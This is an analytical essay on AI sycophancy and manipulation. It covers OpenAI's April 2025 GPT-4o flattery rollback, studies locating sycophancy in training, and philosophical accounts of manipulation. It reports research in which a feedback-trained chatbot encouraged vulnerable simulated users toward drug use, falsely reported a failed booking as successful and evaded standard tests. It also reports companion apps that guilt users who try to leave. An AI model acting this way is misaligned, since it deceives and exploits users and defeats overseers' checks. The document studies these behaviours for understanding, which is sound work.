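On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT began to offer "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea". OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and it began restoring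 the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen the model's memory of earlier conversations make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

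Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own message, often within seconds and without knowing how the advice will turn out. If these users rate flattering replies more highly, adding their ratings to the reward will push the model toward flattery, and so will giving less weight to a signal that discouraged it.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since they may like it partly because it flatters them.

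The episode shows that severe flattery can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users. The cause is less clear, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Users' ratings plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Flattery that appears before preference training

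If preference training were the main source of flattery, models should show little of it before that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. One of its three tests used requests for personal advice and measured how often a model validated the user's feelings, avoided giving direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise. The table gives the average of these rates.

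| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The large increase came with supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example replies. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 76 points in the worked example.

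Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples matters more than human preferences. Their evidence weakens the usual explanation, but larger models had written many of the example replies, and those models had themselves gone through preference training. The small models may therefore have copied a habit that human ratings had helped create in the larger ones.

In all three model families, the replies that won comparisons showed stronger internal signs of sycophancy than the replies that lost, so the preference data favoured sycophancy, as the theory predicts. But a preference for flattery among raters can't explain the largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, which came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify.

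*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. Models with only pre-training rarely dropped a correct answer in response to an objection, but every version with later training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models often dropped correct answers on a similar test after pre-training alone. Models at that stage are not yet trained for conversation and often produce malformed replies, which makes their scores hard to trust and may explain the conflict.

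The evidence as a whole indicates that preference training is one of several contributors to sycophancy. A company that stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might avoid another episode like the one in April 2025 but still have an assistant that validates its users too readily.

### Warmth, praise and agreement

Developers can also make a model more agreeable when they only mean to make it friendlier. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They evaluated more than 400,000 replies about medical advice, false information and conspiracy theories, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*.

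The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The 40% is a relative increase, so a model that had agreed with 20% of such beliefs would now agree with about 28%. When someone asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model corrected the idea, while its warm version called it an "intriguing piece of history" and treated the escape as a real possibility.

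The researchers tried to rule out other explanations for the errors. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), their own summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that the warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard tests of ability and refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also retrained some of the models to sound colder, and these stayed as accurate as before or improved, so retraining in itself did not cause the errors. The effect of warmth was strongest when users expressed sadness, which is also when a kind reply seems most fitting.

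This is strong evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, though it comes from models the researchers altered themselves, not from products on sale. It also adds to the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm tone did not make a given message more persuasive, because warmth may still change which message the model gives.

Friendliness and agreement don't have to go together, however. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for praise and agreement in the internal activity of language models. They recorded this activity for replies with and without a given behaviour, such as exaggerated praise. The average difference between the two gave them a direction for that behaviour. They then added the direction to the model's activity while it wrote, a method called steering, to see how its replies changed.

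Steering the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by about 17 percentage points on average, but changed the rates of correct agreement and praise by about 1 point at most. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards praise changed the rate of praise by 39 points and the rates of the other behaviours by up to 8. So a model can praise more without agreeing more, or vice versa, although the behaviours separate more cleanly in some models than in others.

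The researchers used crude praise, inserting lines such as "You are brilliant" into answers to simple questions, and had no realistic test of praise to check their results against. Even so, the finding suggests that warm models agree more because of their training examples, and that better examples could teach warmth with accuracy. It also means that a company can't assume that fixing one behaviour fixes the other, especially as most tests of sycophancy don't measure praise.

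### Training on feedback from users

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and someone else, so the model learns nothing about the rater, whereas users who rate their own conversations often reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to exploit this information. They simulated all the users because experimenting on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

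Researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

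Even when the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers described the 2% as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model still learned to tell the two groups apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

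A model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently, since encouragement pleases one and sensible advice pleases the other. This also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests did not include the cues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show that 2% of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. It shows what a chatbot may learn in training if some users do. They reproduced the main result with models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding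 questions. That study supports the general mechanism but did not involve singling out vulnerable people.

### When users try to leave

A company that earns money from time spent in its app may value long conversations more than good ratings. Many users announce that they are leaving, which gives an AI companion an obvious chance to extend the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found explicit goodbyes in 11% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

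They then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
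|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps, or about 31% with Flourish included. The apps were real products, but no human was trying to leave, and the figures come from conversations of only a few messages. Flourish focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay, but one app isn't enough to show that the company's purpose made the difference.

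To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built an AI companion and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to say goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
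| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The researchers emphasise how many times more messages people sent, but the multiples look dramatic partly because people who got a friendly goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds. It left something unsaid, so the natural response was to ask about it.

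In this experiment, curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 conversations that continued after a pressuring reply, 75% had the person saying again that they wanted to leave, and 43% had them giving a polite or softened answer, as if to avoid offending the chatbot. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" was equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

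In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and imagined receiving it from an app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. After "I want to say one more thing" it averaged 43, not reliably different from the neutral goodbye. Companies may therefore lose customers if they use crude pressure, but not if they use the most effective kind.

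These experiments give strong evidence that such replies briefly delay people in a single session. They don't show what happens over months, or to someone who needs to go to bed, since the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues call the replies manipulative, but whether they are depends on what counts as manipulation. The experiments also don't show whether the apps behave this way because of training, developers' instructions or something else. Williams and colleagues showed in a simulation that training on feedback can produce harmful persuasion, but not that it produced these apps' replies. A character might also plead with a user to stay because fictional lovers often do.

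### What reduces flattery

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that keeps tuning from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, that penalty would be 0.41, which would cancel the bonus and keep flattery at 10%.

This penalty would not reduce flattery that a model had already learned from example replies, which is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right that most flattery comes from those replies. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic replies. Any such method needs to detect agreement reliably, because a model may learn to endorse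 people in subtle ways that the detector misses.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment. When they scored replies with the Claude 2 preference model, they added text in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring replies then produced more truthful answers than choosing by the ordinary scores. So the preference model could already distinguish truthful replies to some extent but didn't always score them highest.

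Steering can reduce sycophancy without any new training. Yang and colleagues steered their three models away from it on 20 prompts about misguided beliefs, and another model rated the replies from 0 to 100. OLMo 3's sycophancy score fell from 27 to 16. The scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 fell by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance with so few prompts. The replies remained almost as coherent as before. The results are promising, but the test was small and covered only agreement with bad ideas.

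Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the failed booking and began to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety examples helped less, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It raised the model's scores on standard tests while most of the harmful behaviour remained, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

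After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. These steps address the failures OpenAI described, but its two statements include no measurements of the steps' effects. OpenAI also reported that the emergency change to the model's instructions had eased much of the problem, but gave no figures.

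There is less evidence on how to reduce excessive praise in particular. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a direction for praise that developers could in principle turn down, but their main experiments turned it up because the models rarely praised anyone. A fairer test would steer an assistant away from praise while it comments on good and bad stories, and check whether it still tells the writers of good stories that they did well.

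## Where encouragement becomes manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues called it manipulative when a companion app pleads with a user who has said goodbye. Few people would use that word for a teacher who overpraises a first story. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else it involves, and the answer affects how to judge even ordinary encouragement such as "This is strong work, keep going."

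The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. Someone could therefore agree that the teacher manipulates the student a little and still think the teacher does nothing wrong.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which its targets don't notice and couldn't easily discover. People can see a compliment without seeing the reason for it, so some philosophers require only that the intention be hidden. One of them, Gregory Whitfield, adds that the manipulator must be able to plausibly deny that intention.

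Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some people manipulate others without hiding what they are doing. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a man offers drinks to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will cost her a promotion.

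Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that people who see an influence can take it into account. If the daughter can't resist her father's pressure, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This keeps the definition consistent, but it is a strange description of a guilt trip, which most people would call manipulative even if it leaves her a choice.

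Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim. Suppose a car seller appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through the trick. On this view, the seller hasn't manipulated the buyer, although the same appeal would have counted as manipulation with a less alert buyer. A defender can answer that the seller tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as people can lie without deceiving anyone. That answer seems fair, as long as critics may also condemn a company's failed attempts.

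A second group of philosophers and legal scholars define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Klenk reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". Under this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree, which is useful for judging encouragement because a message can combine a reason with an appeal to feeling.

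But much harmless influence hardly engages reflection. People dress up for job interviews, and friends shout "You can do it!" at runners near the end of a race. Klenk argues that people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. Sunstein's defenders can point to the word "sufficiently", because a runner near the finish line has little to deliberate about. But someone must then decide how much reflection each situation calls for, and that decision involves a view about which influences are acceptable.

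Massimo Renzo's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially sophisticated, avoids part of this problem. Renzo thinks manipulators use people's reasoning to interfere with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. That fits false praise well, because the writer may reason sensibly from "remarkable" to "ready for a magazine". It remains unclear whether the reasons that count are those the writer recognises or those the writer really has.

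In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to moving a person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and direct attention to what is important.

This explains how someone can manipulate without deceiving. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant. When Gretel's turn comes, Hansel sulks. She already knows what he wants, so he isn't giving her a false belief, but he is trying to make her give his wish more weight than she should.

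The settings that matter are the ones the influencer considers ideal for the other person. Noggle bases this on a comparison with lying. Someone who sincerely states a falsehood isn't lying, and in the same way, someone who sincerely tries to improve another person's beliefs or feelings isn't manipulating them, even if mistaken about what would improve them. On this view, a speaker who vividly describes starving children because they believe listeners ought to feel sad isn't manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept.

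The philosopher Gillian Brock offered Noggle the counterexample of a sincere advertiser, who appeals to feelings more than reasons but believes the message. Noggle accepts that this isn't manipulation but replies that it may still be wrong for other reasons, just as a racist who sincerely spreads fear may be worse than one who only pretends. This reply works well for individuals. It is less satisfying for a company whose staff have convinced themselves that more time with their product is good for everyone, because their sincerity would mean they weren't manipulating anyone, whatever methods they used.

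Nagging and peer pressure pose a different problem. They can work by making refusal unpleasant, without giving anyone a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

On Klenk's account, someone manipulates a person when they want that person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it will show the person any reasons they have for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this indifference. He used to call it "carelessness", but that suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan every detail.

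Klenk applies the test to notifications from a meditation app. A reminder isn't manipulative if the designers chose it because it shows users why meditating is worthwhile, but it is manipulative if they would have chosen it anyway because it increases use of the app.

Many ordinary influences would then count as manipulation, including much of what sellers do and some of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a weaker accusation than most people intend. Someone who uses Klenk's definition to criticise an AI company still has to explain why indifference to users' reasons is wrong in that case.

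### Whose intentions count

Noggle and Klenk both define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, but it is doubtful whether a language model tries to do anything in the ordinary sense. Du and colleagues attribute its flattery to training and design. They point out that people who flatter often create their own opportunities, for example by steering a conversation towards a topic on which they can praise the other person. AI systems mostly affirm what the user has already expressed.

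One solution is to examine the company's intentions. If its staff tell an assistant to praise every draft because praised users renew their subscriptions, the intention is theirs and the assistant is their tool. This works less well when nobody planned the flattery. Nothing OpenAI published about its GPT-4o update suggests that anyone there wanted the model to praise bad ideas. On Noggle's account, an unintended result of training is not a manipulative act by the company.

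Klenk's account covers more cases, because a company can be indifferent to users' reasons without wanting to mislead them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests it was not indifferent once it knew about the flattery, although wanting to protect its reputation would also explain the withdrawal. A company that discovered the same flattery and kept it because usage was rising would be much harder to defend.

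Another solution is to look at how the system behaves. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) analyse manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They propose calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. This definition doesn't require harm or a decision about whether the system has a mind. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes a related approach, sorting non-accidental influence into different kinds.

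A critic could object that nearly any behaviour shaped by training looks purposeful, just as a thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be warm. The charge of manipulation becomes more informative if someone shows that the behaviour depends on the incentive. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether training rewards longer sessions, then gives both the same 100 good stories and 100 weak ones.

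| Version | Good stories called "strong work" | Weak stories called "strong work" |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for longer sessions | 80 | 10 |
| Reward for longer sessions | 95 | 90 |

These invented figures would show that the reward explains most of the praise for weak work, rather than the quality of the stories. With such figures, we could also answer Klenk's question of whether the system would have sent the sentence anyway, without looking inside the model for an intention. Williams and colleagues found a similar dependence on incentives in simulations where a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who would reward it. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a commercial product because they can't retrain it.

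Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most AI systems then could not grasp cause and effect. If they can't, every influence by an AI might count as manipulative. This argument is weaker now because current models can explain in detail why a scene works. But an assistant that can give good reasons for praising a story may still have praised it because training rewarded praise. Comparing two trained versions would help detect this, but asking the assistant for its reasons would not.

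### One sentence in five situations

The accounts' differences are easier to see when they are applied to the same sentence in several settings. Suppose an assistant tells the new writer, "This is strong work, keep going." The company that builds the assistant is the influencer, and its purpose is known. The philosophers did not discuss this example, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

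| Situation | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Away from the ideal (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and sent because it is true | No | No | No | No |
| False, but meant kindly | Yes, if the writer believes it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| True, but selected because it lengthens sessions | Yes, if the writer can't easily tell why it was sent | Probably not | Usually not | Yes |
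| Requested by a writer who wants cheering on | No | No | No | Yes, but hardly wrong |
| Sent to delay a writer who is trying to leave | Only if the purpose is hidden | Probably | Yes, if the company thinks the writer should go | Yes |

#### True, and sent because it is true

Honest praise isn't manipulative under any of the four accounts. The story's quality gives the writer a reason to continue, and the assistant would have replied differently to a weak story. Sunstein might prefer a reply that explained what makes the story strong, because praise without reasons gives the writer little to reflect on. But a short message isn't manipulative just because a longer one would have been more useful.

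#### False, but meant kindly

The accounts mostly agree that the kind falsehood is manipulative. On Noggle's account, this is because the company tries to give the writer a belief it considers false, even if it means to be kind. On Klenk's, it is because the company wants the writer to keep writing and picks a sentence for its comforting effect, even though the writer may have reasons to continue that the sentence doesn't mention. The case is least clear on Sunstein's account, because the writer may reflect at length on the false information.

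Whether such kindness is wrong is a separate question. A false compliment may do little damage to someone who writes for fun, but it could cost another writer money if they pay an editor or leave a job because of it.

An assistant might call a weak story strong because it judges fiction badly. This is an honest mistake rather than manipulation, since no one has tried to mislead the writer. But poor judgement is an unlikely explanation if the assistant comments more favourably on the same text when the user claims to have written it, as the assistants Sharma and colleagues tested did.

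#### True, but selected because it lengthens sessions

The accounts disagree most about this case. Sunstein has little reason to object, because the sentence is accurate and the writer can think about it as freely as if it had come from an honest critic. Noggle's account also clears the sentence, as long as the company thinks the writer has good reason to go on. Klenk's test counts it as manipulation, because the company would have sent the sentence even if it had shown the writer nothing about the story. On the hidden-influence view, the answer depends on whether writers can easily discover why the assistant praises them.

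Judging one sentence at a time probably makes this case look too innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate information might manipulate people, depending on what is chosen for them to see. Suppose a story has one excellent scene and four poor ones, and the company has found that users stay longer when praised and leave when criticized. An assistant that mentions only the excellent scene will give the writer a false idea of the story without saying anything untrue.

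Noggle would count this as manipulation if the company knows what it is leaving out, because his definition includes deliberately omitting relevant facts. He and Klenk therefore agree more closely about a whole conversation than about a single reply. Judging the whole conversation is also fairer when assessing a product, since a company that selects replies for session length selects thousands of them.

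#### Requested by a writer who wants cheering on

A writer with a deadline may ask only for encouragement. The influence is open, and the writer has already reflected on whether they want it. Klenk's second condition is still met if the assistant encourages them regardless of whether they have reasons to continue. This case shows most clearly why Klenk has to allow that some manipulation is harmless, and it is a reason not to condemn a company on his definition alone.

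A request for cheering covers "keep going" more clearly than "this is strong work", because the second is also a judgment of quality. A writer who asked for cheering in March may have forgotten the request by June and take the judgment seriously. It can then mislead them as much as if they had never asked.

#### Sent to delay a writer who is trying to leave

The same words can be a friendly goodbye, with "keep going" meaning to continue the story another day, and no account objects to that. But the company might have chosen the sentence because it makes people stay. The writer may notice this, and then the influence isn't hidden. The sentence's double meaning also gives the company the plausible deniability that Whitfield describes.

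On Noggle's account, whether the encouragement is manipulative depends on what the company thinks the writer should do. The story's strength is no reason to stay up past midnight, so mentioning it at that moment gives it too much weight. Philosophers who treat manipulation as a kind of pressure would look instead at how unpleasant the assistant makes leaving. A single compliment makes leaving only slightly awkward, but some of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected were openly reproachful.

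None of the four accounts matches ordinary judgment in every row. Klenk's question is the most useful for assessing a product, because training records and experiments can help answer it. But the description of manipulation it tests for also applies to harmless cheering, so a serious accusation needs a further element, such as a hidden purpose or an effort to keep users from doing what they have decided to do.

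### Whether awareness removes the wrong

Noggle and Klenk both argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Many people know that AI assistants flatter, but they may still be manipulated, even when they recognise a particular compliment as flattery. Noggle points out that people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in. Klenk describes an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how they work, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who found it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

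Flattery can work on people who recognise it, as it did in the experiment by Fogg and Nass. That doesn't make such flattery manipulative, since a person can enjoy a compliment without being misled by it.

People may also notice less of an assistant's praise than they expect to. Sun and a colleague told some of their assistants to praise users and others to avoid praise entirely. Participants rated how complimentary, warm and friendly their assistant was on a seven-point scale. The assistants told to praise averaged 4.97 and the others 4.81. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny given how different the instructions were. Participants may regard any polite assistant as friendly, or be so used to compliments from software that they hardly notice them.

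Perceived authenticity also fell only slightly, from 4.03 to 3.55, when a complimentary assistant moved towards the user's opinion as well. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) summarises this by saying that people could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them. That somewhat overstates the result, because a half-point difference shows only mild suspicion. Sun's concern that a neutral tone makes agreement harder to detect is reasonable, but users may find an assistant authentic and still notice that it is agreeing with them.

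The conversations also didn't reliably change participants' average opinion of driverless cars. The average alone is limited reassurance, because an assistant that agrees with everyone would push supporters and sceptics in opposite directions, and the two shifts could cancel out. But most individual opinions changed little or not at all. Still, a conversation of about six minutes can't show what happens after months of agreement.

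Some users test chatbots for flattery themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users became suspicious of stock openings such as "Perfect". Others submitted business ideas they knew to be bad, pretended to be someone else, or asked the same question in different ways and got contradictory answers. Some gave the same request to a rival assistant and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise.

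Many of them then wrote instructions asking for criticism, and others worded their questions so that the assistant couldn't guess which answer they wanted. One user had learned to skip the compliments. Some switched to another assistant, and some stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

Other users wanted the flattery to stay. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concern. They got these figures by counting words, a crude way to detect feelings, so the two are best treated as about equal. The users who valued affirmation included people dealing with trauma or loneliness, and some said it had saved their lives.

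The study can't show how many users notice flattery, because the researchers searched for words associated with it, and people who have never noticed it have no reason to post about it. The study does show that noticing flattery gives people choices, such as changing their instructions or leaving. A user who recognises the flattery and decides to keep it is in much the same position as the writer who asked for cheering.

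But users need to know more than that a compliment is exaggerated. Someone who skips the compliments avoids the exaggeration but may not realise that the assistant has also left out criticism. A user may also know that the assistant is friendly without knowing that the company chose its friendliest replies by measuring session length. If a message is wrong because of its purpose, recognising its style does little to remove that wrong.

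Another obstacle, according to Du and colleagues, is that an assistant usually flatters someone in private. People often flatter in front of others, who may laugh at an absurd compliment or warn the recipient. The Reddit forum partly makes up for the lack of witnesses, because users can compare the praise they got and find that the assistant called everyone's question brilliant.

Telling users why an assistant encourages them would help more than telling them that AI can flatter. If a company disclosed in the assistant's settings that it sends encouraging messages because they make people stay longer, the influence would no longer be hidden. Klenk's verdict would be the same, since the company would still not be choosing messages for the reasons those messages give users. The disclosure would also do little for people who see the pressure and give in anyway, as many did when a chatbot tried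 to stop them from leaving. Awareness removes most of the wrong only when people can also easily refuse the influence.

### Manipulation and damage to motivation

Manipulative encouragement doesn't have to weaken people's interest in what they are doing. The made-up feedback in the laboratory studies that Fong and colleagues combined was meant to give people false beliefs about how well they had done. That is manipulation on Noggle's account, even if the research justified it. Yet the positive feedback left people more motivated than the criticism did.

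A company could do the same. It might choose accurate, specific compliments only because they keep people in the app, and its users might come to enjoy writing more. Their enjoyment would be a real benefit and would count in the company's favour, but it wouldn't show that the company had been open with them about why it praised them.

Honest encouragement can also do damage. A teacher who believes a student is gifted may tell them they are a natural, which may make the first rejection harder to take. The teacher chose the wrong kind of praise, but hid nothing and was trying to give the student a true belief.

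Klenk and Hancock (2019) similarly argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that separately. The same applies to motivation. Even if there is evidence that a company chooses praise to lengthen sessions, only a measure such as free choice can show whether users have lost interest in writing.

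Manipulative encouragement can also undermine motivation when people discover that they have been flattered. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one of the Reddit users that a project would succeed. After learning that the assistant tended to please people, the user lost all motivation, gave up the project and no longer knew what to believe. A single post can't show how common this is, and the project may have been failing anyway. But the post suggests a delayed harm that an experiment would miss if it measured motivation only while participants still believed the praise.

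Praise that has been changed to protect motivation may still be manipulative. An assistant could praise people's revisions instead of calling them naturals, which would probably be safer for their motivation. But if the company chose the new wording because it lengthened sessions even more, its reasons for praising people would be no better than before.

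## Rules for supportive AI responses and how well the evidence backs them

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against flattery, and lawmakers have begun to regulate AI systems that manipulate people or act as companions. Few of these rules would help a developer decide how an assistant should respond to a weak short story. Research on praise can provide some of that guidance, but the case for some sensible rules is mainly ethical.

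### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

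OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences. It kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage from the new text warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think, but not to treat its guess as a decision they have already made. So an assistant could tell the new writer that editors often dislike endings that depend on coincidence, and let the writer decide whether to change the ending.

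The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more concrete about feedback on people's work. It called for the assistant to be a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The approved reply calls the poem fun, relatable and evocative, suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected reply is similarly complimentary but doesn't mention the pattern. A model could therefore follow the example by adding criticism without reducing its praise, and still give every haiku the same compliments.

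That rule was a default, which explicit instructions could override. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the new version are still defaults that users and developers can change. This lets a writer ask the model to cheer them on. It may also let a company instruct a companion app built on OpenAI's model to flatter everyone, unless OpenAI's separate usage policies prevent this.

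Anthropic published its current rules for Claude in January 2026 and uses them in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage excessive use of itself when that isn't in the person's interest. Claude may not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Companies that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality, but can't have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

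Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. By this test, Claude could rewrite a paragraph for someone in a hurry, but should hesitate more before doing so for a writer who wants to get better at fiction.

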